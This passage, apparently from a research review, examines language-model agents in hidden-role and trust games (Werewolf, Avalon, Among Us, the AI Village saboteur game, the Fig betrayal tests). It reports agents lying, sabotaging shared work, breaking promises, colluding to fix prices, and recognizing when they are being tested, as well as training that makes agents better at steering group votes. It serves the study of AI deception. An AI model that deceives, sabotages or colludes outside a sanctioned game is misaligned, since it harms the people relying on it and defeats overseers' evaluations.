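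Carminati and colleagues also calculated exact values for Avalon. In this game, a loyal player called Merlin knows who all the hidden opponents are except Mordred. The hidden team can still win at the end by guessing who Merlin is. Percival, who is also loyal, sees Merlin and the hidden opponent Morgana but doesn't know which is which.

| Special roles in play | Loyal side wins, five players | Loyal side wins, six players |
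|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 33% |
| Merlin | 67% | 75% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41% | 52% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 28% | 29% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 56% | not solved |

Hiding players' roles cuts the loyal side's chance of winning five-player Avalon without special roles from 100% to less than a third. In the worst game of this kind, secrecy divides the loyal side's chance of winning by the number of possible hidden teams, which is 10 when two of five players are hidden opponents.

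For a fixed number of players, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time if players can exchange private messages and the hidden team is a minority whose members act as a single player. Loyal players can then use cryptography to imitate a trusted adviser who collects everyone's information and recommends moves. If all messages are public, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. People and language models don't run cryptographic protocols when they play, so the game values computed this way describe perfect play and don't predict actual results.

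### Language models as villagers and werewolves

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 31,472 games of Werewolf between language models current in February 2026. Each game had two werewolves, four villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who protects one player each night. The researchers estimated how much each model helped or hurt its side's chances in each role. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated highest and helped their side in every role. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini hurt its side in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning hurt their side as the Seer, perhaps because they could not share what they knew without drawing suspicion.

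The rules strongly affected which side won. Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight roles in 500 games under each set of rules, and the villagers' side won 73.4% of games under the standard rules. The Seer could announce its role immediately and the Doctor could protect it every night, which the werewolves had no good way to counter. When the researchers barred the Doctor from protecting itself or the same player two nights in a row, let tied votes remove nobody, and rotated the speaking and voting order, the villagers' side won only 56.7%.

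With random voting and no Seer or Doctor, the villagers would win about 23% of games (8/35) if the game starts at night and no votes are tied. Models clearly do better, but the special roles account for some of the difference, and the experiment doesn't show how much comes from reading other players.

Other experiments favor the werewolves. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), they won notably more often than villagers with every model and prompt tested, and the best agent identified other players' roles correctly only 32.6% of the time. *CaM-Wolf* attributes these results mainly to the models' limited ability to handle uncertainty. The agents did use older models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, but random voting would also give werewolves an advantage.

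*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine-player games with three werewolves. Software kept a running estimate of each player's likely role and showed it to the agents. Across 200 matched pairs of games, the villagers' side won 20.5% of games without the estimates and 39.0% with them.

Gao and colleagues treat the cause of this result as unresolved. It is consistent with agents failing because they lose track of who is suspicious, but agents' actions matched the estimates only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates to the werewolves alone helped the villagers' side more than giving them to the villagers' side alone. One visible change was that the witch, a villager-side role with a single dose of poison, used it on allies less often.

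### Detecting lies

Finding a liar and finding a hidden opponent are different tasks. *Looking Into The Past* (2026), which tries to detect deceptive messages in Avalon, points out that players on both sides may lie. Merlin is loyal but has to hide what he knows. A perfect lie detector would therefore flag some loyal players. It would also miss a hidden opponent who misled the group using only true statements.

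In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), agents running DeepSeek were right at least 99% of the time when they flagged deception with at least 95% confidence. Agents running Llama never reached that confidence. Accuracy on confident flags does not measure how many lies the agents failed to flag.

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) proposes having observing agents state their beliefs about both the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation. This can reveal when an accusation backfires, which a count of correctly labeled lies would miss. It is also closer to what decides a vote, since a hidden opponent needs the group to believe the wrong thing and may not need to lie to achieve that.

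### What training improves

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained small open models on several hidden-role games. When they rewarded only winning, the results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but finished at 0.38. Rewarding only winning raises the credit assignment problem again, and the problem is harder here because some of the players are lying.

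Rewarding a narrower skill, guessing who is on which side, worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct guesses in Avalon, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 55% to 78%. Calling everyone loyal in a five-player game would be right 60% of the time, so the model began below that baseline and ended well above it. In Werewolf, its accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

Researchers also trained agents to influence votes. In One Night Werewolf, a Minion knows who the werewolf is and tries to get the group to vote for someone else. After training, other players voted for the Minion's chosen target more often with all five models. The increase ranged from 2.1% for Qwen3-4B to 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B. Persuasion can hurt a player's own side when the player suspects the wrong person. Prompting Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence others, without also asking it to work out their roles, cut its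 side's win rate in Werewolf from 21% to 12%. With both instructions, the win rate was 34%.

The largest gains came from training all the players on one side together. Their win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10% to 95% in nine-player Werewolf. The training rewarded them for identifying roles and influencing votes, and used the win rate only as a check.

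These numbers may overstate how well the agents learned to read opponents. Teammates who share a trained policy may also share habits of speech that an untrained opponent lacks. A player could then recognize teammates because they talk the way it does, and those habits would work like the password in Carminati and colleagues' argument. Zhang and colleagues could test this by having the same trained model play both sides. If the win rate fell sharply, that would mean the agents had mostly learned to recognize one another.

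### Among Us in a simulated world

In most of these games, players deceive one another only through talk and votes. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us inside the video game Minecraft, where agents also see images and move around. Two imposters try to kill six crewmates, who each have three jobs to finish. Anyone who finds a body can call a meeting, where the players talk and vote. The imposters also win if the match runs past 200 steps.

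Twelve models played 1,152 matches, with each model facing every model, including itself, as both imposters and crewmates. Google's Gemini-3-flash had the highest win rate as the imposters, at 70.8%, while Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B each won 36.5%. Models that did well as imposters also tended to do well as crewmates (correlation 0.71).

Another language model labeled 23 kinds of deceptive behavior in the matches of the three models that were best as imposters and the three that were worst. The best three pretended to do a crewmate's job 12.6 times per game and the worst three 1.9 times, which was the clearest difference between the groups. Ahn and colleagues conclude that what imposters do matters more than what they say. However, six models are very few for a correlation, and in a separate set of 192 matches with two other models, imposters who faked more jobs were no more likely to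 win. In those matches, the behaviors most closely linked to winning were killing when no witness was near and then running away.

Crewmates won 105 of the 192 matches, 98 by finishing the jobs and only 7 by voting out both imposters. A crewmate's win rate in this game is therefore a poor measure of its ability to spot deception.

The software around the model also made a large difference. Imposters won 60% of games against crewmates running GPT-4.1-mini, but only 25% when those crewmates used a different method for remembering events and planning. When imposters had only a first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave both sides a map with everyone's last known position. The main results therefore leave out much of the difficulty of deceiving someone in a physical space.

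### The AI Village saboteur game

The AI Village is a public project in which language-model agents work together with their own computers, memory and a group chat. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes 12 of these agents building a role-playing game while some secretly tried to sabotage it. Each morning every agent privately rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip a recognizable reference to an egg into the game. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next day.

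Unlike werewolves, these saboteurs did not know who the others were, and nobody knew how many there were. With a six-sided die, there would be an average of two saboteurs a day, and none on about one day in nine.

| Agent | What it did as a saboteur |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Succeeded on its second try with an egg shape that the others' text filters could not catch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Refused at first, then succeeded on its second try |
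| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refused at first, then took part and got caught |
| GPT-5.1 | Planned to write the team's egg scanner itself, then lost its nerve and forgot to sabotage |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Got caught after defending the addition of omelettes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Announced its plan in the group chat |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 | Never rolled a 1 |

The group also punished GPT-5, which was not a saboteur. Technical problems had kept it quiet, which made the others suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's files. The vote against GPT-5 was unanimous, and GPT-5 apologized.

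The die gave some agents two chances and others none, so these results are no basis for ranking the models. They do show that when the agents had real work to do, clumsy work looked like sabotage, a problem that the mathematics of Mafia leaves out.

### Trust among players who know their team

The theory assumes that a hidden team acts as one, but language models have not always managed this. Blood on the Clocktower is a relative of Werewolf in which players have different powers and can send private messages. In a few dozen games between agents running Claude models from 2024 and 2025, the evil players knew who their teammates were but mostly planned alone. One evil player, the Demon, learns three good roles that nobody holds, which evil players can safely claim as disguises. The Demon never told its teammates these roles. When a prompt told evil players to share this information, they did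 only that, and the Spy, who knows every player's role, still didn't share what it knew.

The good players had more reason for caution, but they never came to trust anyone as human players often do by the end of a game. They could also accept claims too readily. In one game, a player who had proved her loyalty invented a rule, and three teammates repeated it to justify executing another player, who happened to be the Demon. These are impressions from reading the games, and newer models may cooperate better. The games suggest that knowing who is on one's side does not by itself produce teamwork.

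### Assigned and chosen betrayal

A werewolf who lies to the villagers is being loyal to the other werewolves, and would be a traitor only if he secretly helped the villagers. Braverman and colleagues assume this loyalty in their model, where players want their group to win and don't care whether they themselves survive.

Hidden-role games therefore measure how well players deceive, detect deception and coordinate under suspicion. They reveal little about how likely a player is to turn on a team it has joined. To study that, an experimenter has to leave the choice to the player, as when agents can leave after mistreatment or when a change in incentives tempts them to break a deal. The results from Among Us fit this view, because the models that won as imposters also made the best crewmates. General skill at the game would explain both results, while a treacherous disposition would make the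 second one surprising. Ahn and colleagues describe what they measured as "game-bounded" deception.

A role fixes which side a player wins with, but the player still decides how to behave. Agents with the same role in the AI Village behaved differently, and two refused to sabotage at all. In *Triadic Werewolf*, models differed sharply in how often they deceived others as the Doctor, a role on the villagers' side. How much more or less a player deceives than its role requires could reveal something about its willingness to deceive. An agent that wants to betray its team can also do more damage if it lies well, and Zhang and colleagues showed that training can make an agent better at steering votes away from a guilty player.

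There is reason to use hidden-role games to study whether agents are willing to work against their teams, but the existing evidence is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called its refusal ethical, but it also said that sabotage would risk getting it voted out of building the game, and it took part without hesitation when it had another chance. Lying in these games can also be loyal, as when a Doctor lies to protect the village. A better test would privately offer each player the saboteur's role, let it decline, and guarantee that nobody could vote it out. Refusals would then be harder to explain as fear of exclusion, and an agent that accepted would have chosen to work against its team.

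## How defection is provoked and counted

In Werewolf, a role card settles which side a player is on, but an agent that turns on its partners by choice has no card to check. Suppose two teams in the Red-Black Game play Black for nine rounds and one of them plays Red in the tenth. The move gains that team 30 points, and it could be any of four things:

| What the move may be | What would help to identify it |
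|---|---|
| A betrayal | A promise or settled arrangement that the team knew it was breaking |
| Ordinary competitive play | A rule, stated at the start, on whether promises bind |
| A mistake | A version in which Red gains nothing, since a confused team may play it anyway |
| Obedience to the prompt | A version without an instruction to win |

Before play starts, an experimenter has to set up a commitment that the players understand, a stated norm about keeping it, and a payoff for breaking it. Without that payoff, players give up nothing by keeping a promise, so keeping it shows little, much as favoritism shows little in Chen's agents, who gave up nothing to practice it.

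The experimenter also needs a *matched control*, a version of the game without the temptation but otherwise the same. If teams play Red in 50% of last rounds when doing so gains them 30 points, and in 40% when it gains them nothing, the temptation accounts for only 10 of those 50 percentage points.

In some studies of defection, the researchers decide which agents defect. For *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) generated uncooperative agents and put them in groups that shared a resource. Groups of cooperative agents survived all 12 rounds, while any type of uncooperative behavior could make a group collapse within one to seven rounds. This design measures how much damage defectors do, but not how readily an agent would choose to defect.

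### How Fig builds a test

Fig, the system that Gu and colleagues built to draw out chosen behaviors, leaves the choice to the player. It works in five steps:

1. **Description.** A language model turns a plain description of a behavior into a definition and up to 15 narrower behaviors. Another prompt writes the scoring rules, before anyone has chosen a game.
2. **Choice of game.** A model picks suitable games from a catalog of 135 text games. Another invents new ones without seeing the catalog.
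3. **Changes.** A model proposes changes to the rules, to the opponents or to what the player reads. For betrayal, the new rules might favor whoever moves last while the opponent commits to cooperating first.
4. **Construction.** A coding agent builds the altered game and two scripted players, one that keeps the norm and one that breaks it. The software rejects the game if both produce the same actions or the same outcome. Further checks require the opening instructions to state the norm, and remove games that a player can already win by ordinary sensible play.
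5. **Scoring.** Each episode receives separate labels for attempt, execution and success.

An *attempt* is a concrete step toward the behavior, even if it fails. *Execution* means the player completed the defining action, and *success* means the action had its intended effect. Betrayal requires an arrangement or expectation that is already established, and a stated intention to break it is not enough. For betrayal, the definitions of execution and success are nearly identical, so the success label adds little information.

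A language model labels each episode, and the software also checks the game record where it can. If a check finds the behavior, the episode counts as positive regardless of the model's label. Otherwise the model's label stands, so a faulty check can raise the count but never lower it. In a test on 57 cases, the model's labels matched a human reviewer's 86% of the time, about as often as two reviewers agreed with each other.

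In one episode, Claude Haiku 4.5 traded goods with an opponent for 16 turns. The opponent proposed a two-stage deal and asked the model to accept it by sending an exact sentence. The model refused at first, then sent the sentence and received two units of ore for one of wheat. It then had a clear opportunity to betray the opponent by keeping the ore and ignoring the second stage, but it made the second trade and gave its commitment as the reason.

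### Attempt rates and the rise over controls

Gu and colleagues ran each of five models three times on each of 204 scenarios, for 3,060 episodes. The rise shown in the table is the difference in percentage points between altered games and their matched controls.

| Behavior | Scenarios | Episodes with an attempt | Scenarios with a control | Rise over control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
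| Cooperation | 50 | 79.6% | 16 | 14.7 | −2.7 to 35.1 |
| Exploiting loopholes | 28 | 30.3% | 7 | 20.0 | 1.1 to 44.4 |
| Deception | 31 | 54.8% | 12 | 5.9 | −4.5 to 17.6 |
| Covert coordination | 24 | 13.3% | 7 | −0.2 | −4.3 to 3.8 |
| Betrayal | 38 | 49.7% | 8 | 9.4 | −15.2 to 31.9 |
| Sabotage | 33 | 43.1% | 10 | 16.0 | 2.0 to 32.0 |
| All six | 204 | 45.2% (average) | 60 | 10.9 (average) | 4.2 to 18.1 |

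Fig searches for games that reward betrayal, so the 49.7% betrayal rate does not measure how often these models break agreements in general. The same models would betray more often in a set of more tempting games. The rate also includes betrayals that would have happened without Fig's changes.

Two scenarios show why the increase in attempt rate over the control is a better measure of an intervention's effect than the attempt rate alone. In a game about forming coalitions, players tried to cooperate in all 15 episodes when the opponent offered them a profitable split, but also in 14 of 15 control episodes. In an auction, players tried to exploit a loophole in 13 of 15 episodes, compared with 2 of 15 in the control. Attempt rates were high in both altered games, but only the change to the auction raised the rate much.

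For betrayal alone, the rise is too uncertain to show that Fig's changes had any effect, because only 8 of the 38 scenarios had a control. If those 8 resemble the rest, the models would have attempted betrayal in about 40% of episodes without Fig's changes. Many scenarios have no control because the intervention creates the whole opportunity, so the attempt rate is the only figure available for them.

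The 73-point rise in the auction scenario cannot be attributed to any single change, because three things changed at once. The auction normally rejects bids that add up to more than a player's 100 coins. The altered version checked each bid separately, so a player could bid 70 on each of two items. Players were also told about the new check, and a scripted opponent replaced a model-driven one.

### The instruction to win, refusals and scripted opponents

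A player who breaks a promise may be following the instruction to "play to win the game", which every player read. Some scenarios also included an instruction to honor a commitment, so the player had to choose between the two. The instruction to win appeared in both the altered games and the controls, so it can't explain the rise in defection by itself, though it may make players respond more strongly to a temptation.

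Gu and colleagues also tried a longer instruction that told players to explore the game and not to assume the written rules fully described it. Betrayal attempts rose by 12.9 points, more than the 9.4 points from redesigning the games, although the two comparisons cover different sets of scenarios. An attempt rate therefore depends on the general instructions as well as the game and the model.

The five models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max Prime and Grok 4.7. Gu and colleagues left Claude models out of this comparison because of refusals and treated refusals by the other models as missing data. If a model refuses because it objects to the behavior, leaving it out makes betrayal look more common among language models than it is. Leaving refusals out is reasonable if they are unrelated to what the model would have done. The models in the average also differed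 widely, with GPT-5.6 Sol attempting betrayal 34.8 points more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An opponent that follows a script can be so trusting or so rigid that the player has little reason to treat it as a partner. Human reviewers rated 13 of 30 episodes with fully scripted opponents as realistic. With *hybrid* opponents, which follow a script at key moments and otherwise use a language model to choose their moves, they rated 29 of 30 as realistic. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two batches used different games and the first two reviewers often disagreed. Hybrid opponents can also contradict themselves. In the trading episode, the opponent used its language model to announce that cooperation was over, but later followed its script and made the promised concession.

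### Scoring reasons and messages

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored 11 language models and 50 people on their moves, stated reasons and messages in 24 games. They scored the moves with fixed rules, and the reasons and messages with another language model, Claude Opus 4.5.

In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

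| Rounds | Cooperative moves | Concern for others in stated reasons | Self-interest in stated reasons | Strength of commitments in messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 22 |

The moves showed no sign of defection before round 10, but the reasons had already become more selfish and the promises vaguer, so a mistake in the last round is an unlikely explanation. The best evidence for this comes from the self-interest scores for rounds 4 to 9. The scoring model was given each move along with the reason for it, so the defection itself could have influenced the round 10 score.

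Whether this was a betrayal depends on the definition. Kimi-K2-Thinking kept a friendly tone but avoided a clear promise about the final round. Under Fig's definition, nine rounds of cooperation could establish an expectation, and breaking that expectation would count as betrayal. A stricter definition would require a broken promise. In a sample report from the same benchmark, an agent meets the stricter definition by writing "I will keep cooperating to the end" in round 9 and then defecting in round 10.

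Xie and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the choice. A mismatch between reasons and messages also doesn't prove deceit. In the hardest group of games, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale averaged 94 for its reasoning and 58 for its messages, while people averaged 77.5 and 84.7. Xie and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to poor communication.

Their benchmark compares games with and without messages, but it has no matched versions that add or remove a temptation, so it is better suited to describing a betrayal than to finding what provoked it. Fig's players also write a private reason for each move, which an experimenter could score in both the altered game and its control.

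### Agents that recognize the experiment

A model's training data may describe the game it is playing. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit updated in September 2026, examined 576 simulations from 350 papers and found that 91.1% broke at least one of six conditions. Under these conditions, agents should have varied backgrounds, interact with one another, remember what happened and not recognize the experiment. The instructions should not steer the result, and the researchers should compare the results with data on real people.

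Six recent models guessed the purpose of an experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. Hidden-role games were especially easy to recognize. At least half of the models guessed the purpose in 93.3% of those studies.

The models also flagged 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents toward the result. That figure is less reliable, because the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers and often flagged harmless descriptions of personality.

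The auditors repeated five experiments to see how much such flaws matter. In one, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, and 56% of them came to believe a false story. When the auditors removed that instruction, 33% did. In another, about how social networks grow, the original pattern remained after the corrections.

The audit is about whether simulations support conclusions about people. For research on the agents themselves, their recognition of a known experiment matters if they would behave differently in a situation that did not look like one.

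Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised the possibility that agents in one experiment might have been repeating published results. In that experiment, pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word, and the whole population settled on one. Given the rules, most of the 14 models that Barrie and Törnberg tested identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a match. They doubt that disguising a game helps, because a model can still identify its structure, and suggest inventing a game that can't be in the model's training data.

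Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original experiments, answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that recognizing the game does not let an agent predict which word the population will choose. Small committed minorities also overturned established words, which would not happen if agents were following a memorized script.

This is a good defense of Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment, but it does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where there is a definite answer in the literature about what to do in a known last round. They chose a coordination game partly to avoid that problem.

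Fig's invented games are a partial remedy. In one, Archive Custodians, a player can promise to release an archive in exchange for support that requires a sacrifice, then either share the archive or keep it. These games have no published solutions, but a player may still recognize the choice between keeping and breaking a promise. Only 5 of the 38 betrayal scenarios came from invented games.

### The same behavior from different causes

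Reproducing a pattern does not show what produced it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers, but not in the way most people do. Similarly, a team of agents may stop cooperating because it is exploiting its partners, because it expects them to stop, or because it is continuing a pattern in the text.

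One way to find out why agents defect is to remove possible causes one at a time. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. They ran the game with and without discussion, and with and without a system that let agents avoid partners they had rated badly. They also asked each agent in private what contribution was typical and what was acceptable. An agent that withholds its tokens is free riding if it expects others to contribute, but it may only be protecting itself if it expects nobody to.

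However, asking about expectations itself raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens out of 10, depending on the model. Discussion raised GPT-4o-mini's contributions by 2.33 tokens without the questions but by only 0.96 with them, and the smaller increase was not statistically clear. An experiment that measures expectations therefore needs a control without the questions.

Muralidharan and colleagues also replaced four of the agents with others that had lower standards for contributing. When they did this after 20 rounds, the gap between the newcomers and the rest nearly disappeared within five rounds. When they did it after only 10 rounds, some of the gap remained. Two groups with the same contribution rate may therefore differ in how well they withstand defectors.

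Removing a possible cause of defection is informative only if the agents respond to it. Most models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* kept contributing even when there was no risk of a loss. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports a similar result in giving games, where agents gave almost unanimously in every round but the last, and changing the payoffs made no difference across twelve versions of the prompt. A control that only removes the reward for defecting would show no effect on such agents, but this would not show that they were loyal.

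### Which problems controls can fix

A matched control is best at correcting for players' mistakes and general habits. In one of Fig's games, a player misread a count of occupied spaces as a payoff and wrongly concluded that an ally had defected. Subtracting the control cancels out such errors on average if players make them equally often in both versions, but not if the altered rules are harder to follow.

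Controls can also separate causes if the experimenter changes one thing at a time. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) recommends this, along with repeating each comparison under reworded prompts. Changing one thing at a time would have prevented the confounding in Tonini and Galke's tournaments, where the agents' stated goal changed together with the teams.

Rewording a prompt matters because a single version can hide an effect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave pairs of GPT-5.2 agents the same strategic personality in two formats. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain format and 23.0% with the more descriptive one. Against fixed opponents, the same change of format moved cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average, so the two agents were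 amplifying each other's response. An incentive to cooperate could raise cooperation by at most 1.8 points with the plain format, and an incentive to defect could lower it by at most 23 points with the descriptive one. Two careful experiments could therefore reach different conclusions about the same incentive because they described the players differently.

The size of this problem depends on the model. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so Ye and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the variations tested. For a study of betrayal, that means running the tempting game and its control in several wordings and reporting how much the difference between game and control varies.

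Adding more controls doesn't solve every problem. If an agent recognizes both versions as tests, the difference between them shows only how it behaves in tests. Controls also can't ensure that stated reasons are honest or show what a model that refused to play would otherwise have done. Nor can they settle whether a friendly tone and nine rounds of cooperation amount to a promise. Experimenters have to decide that before the first round, and readers need to know what they decided before comparing betrayal rates.

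## How far results from games carry

A matched control can show that a temptation led agents to break a deal in one game, but not that it would have the same effect anywhere else. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it.

Some parts of a result are likely to hold more widely than others. Players in Goren and Bornstein's contests contributed far more often when teammates could talk. The increase is unlikely to be exactly the same size with other players and other stakes. But talk within a team may well raise contributions in many settings, and the idea that promises between teammates reduce free riding, which explains the increase, may apply even more widely.

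### Levitt and List's doubts and Camerer's reply

Economists have long disputed how much laboratory games reveal about behavior elsewhere. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Steven Levitt and John List doubted that people are as generous in markets as they are in experiments. They wrote the utility a person gets from an action *a* as

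*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

A player's choice can depend on both the money it brings and the moral satisfaction or discomfort that comes with it. Both depend on the stakes, but the moral feelings also depend on social norms and on how closely other people are watching. Experimenters record every choice and usually pay small amounts, so moral concerns may weigh more heavily in a laboratory than elsewhere. People who volunteer for experiments may also differ from those who face similar decisions at work.

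In the Red-Black Game, whether a player keeps a promise can depend on the stakes. Suppose she dislikes breaking a promise to play Black as much as losing 10 points. She will keep it in an ordinary round, where playing Red would gain her 3 points, but break it in the last round, where playing Red would gain her 30. An experimenter who ran only ordinary rounds would conclude that she never breaks a promise.

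List had found something similar among sports-card dealers. In an experiment, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. At a trade show, where they did not know that List had sent the buyers, dealers with little prospect of repeat business mostly stopped doing so.

In his reply, *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015), Colin Camerer looked at studies that had deliberately matched a laboratory task to a setting outside the laboratory. He found no replicated case in which the laboratory result failed to hold. He also reanalyzed List's data and argued that the difference between the experiment and the trade show was statistically weak. More broadly, he argued that most experiments test general principles about incentives and do not try to forecast behavior in one particular market. A result from one market may not hold in another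 either.

Camerer's evidence comes from experiments that closely match a situation outside the lab, and experiments on two-team contests rarely do. Bornstein designed his games to isolate the conflict between a member's interests and the team's, rather than to reproduce a particular strike or war. They are therefore better suited to testing explanations than to predicting how often people will defect.

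### What simple contests leave out

Each row of the table changes one feature of the token contest between teams of three or of the Red-Black Game.

| What the contests leave out | Example of a change | How the result could change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain payoffs | A token may be worth 3 points to each member of the team instead of 1 | A selfish member contributes if she thinks 3 is more likely than 1 |
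| Unclear team membership | Nobody knows which side one of the six players is on | Players hold back for fear of helping an opponent, and look like free riders |
| Overlapping loyalties | A member of team A has a friend in team B | A loyal member may keep her token to protect her friend |
| Outside institutions | A court fines teams that break a truce in round 10, and catches half of them | A fine above 60 points makes the 30-point betrayal unprofitable |
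| Long futures | Nobody knows which round will be the last | The threat of retaliation can deter defection in every round |
| Real losses | Players risk their savings or their safety | They may attack less, or find it harder to forgive an attack |

Suppose the member with a friend in team B cares equally about her own points, her two teammates' and her friend's. If she contributes a token, she loses 1 point, her teammates gain 2 between them and her friend loses 1, so the four of them are no better off overall. If she had a second friend in team B, contributing would leave the five of them 1 point worse off overall. She would then keep her token to avoid that loss rather than to free ride.

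The effect of a long future is also easy to calculate. Suppose every round of the Red-Black Game is an ordinary one, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. Two teams that always play Black earn 3 points a round. A team that plays Red against Black earns 6 once, and then loses 3 in every later round if the other team retaliates for good. Cooperation pays at least as well if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 − 3δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3.

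In the standard game, where everyone knows that round 10 is the last, two selfish teams should play Red throughout. A one-in-three chance of another round after each round is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, though mutual defection is still an equilibrium too.

The effect of real losses is harder to predict, because in most experiments the worst result is a smaller payment. Higher stakes make betrayal more tempting and a long conflict more damaging, and the payoffs alone don't determine which effect will be stronger in people who are frightened or angry.

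Simple contests also leave out people who are not playing. All six players gain from a truce in the token contest, so a truce looks like a good outcome. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which between three and eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Such a truce among sellers would mean higher prices for their customers.

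### The same game in other words

Rewording a game is the smallest change to the original experiment because the payoffs stay the same, but it often changes the results. It did so with people in Weisel and Zultan's experiment, and with language-model agents in Chen's experiment and in Hsing and colleagues'. However, the effect of shared history that Chen found held under every wording in the stronger OpenAI models.

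The amount of cooperation in a single version of a game is a poor basis for prediction. A difference in cooperation between two conditions is more useful if its direction stays the same across several wordings of the game, but most experiments with language models have not included this check.

### Unfamiliar games and partners

Hsing and colleagues' training carried over from voting in the Red-Black Game to trading in Sugarscape. The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested transfer more broadly. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams of entrants submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the entrants wrote the surrounding software, such as the memory and planning steps.

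Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios. The organizers then scored the agents on 14 scenarios that the entrants had not seen, with unfamiliar partners. In one type of scenario, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, and those who keep working still earn their pay. In another, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and the elders must also satisfy their own villagers. Sometimes copies of the submitted agent formed the majority, and sometimes the agent was a visitor among players with their own customs.

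Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five clearly beat the organizers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Agents did worst in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior. Requiring any one of these skills lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Several entrants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios. This is better evidence of poor transfer than a low average, which could mean only that the scenarios were hard. Smith and colleagues say the entrants may have fitted their agents to the public scenarios. The model sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply. It is also far weaker than current models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

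*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 newer models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were fairly similar in coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

| Models, older to newer within OpenAI and Google | Cooperation |
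|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Anthropic: two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.3%, 39.8% |
| Anthropic: four Sonnet and Opus models | 69.0% to 71.5% |

An experiment on one model may therefore reveal little about its successor. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The table implies a smaller rise in defection, from about 50% to 94%, but even that is enough to overturn a finding about teamwork. Cooperation declined only among OpenAI's small models, as the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

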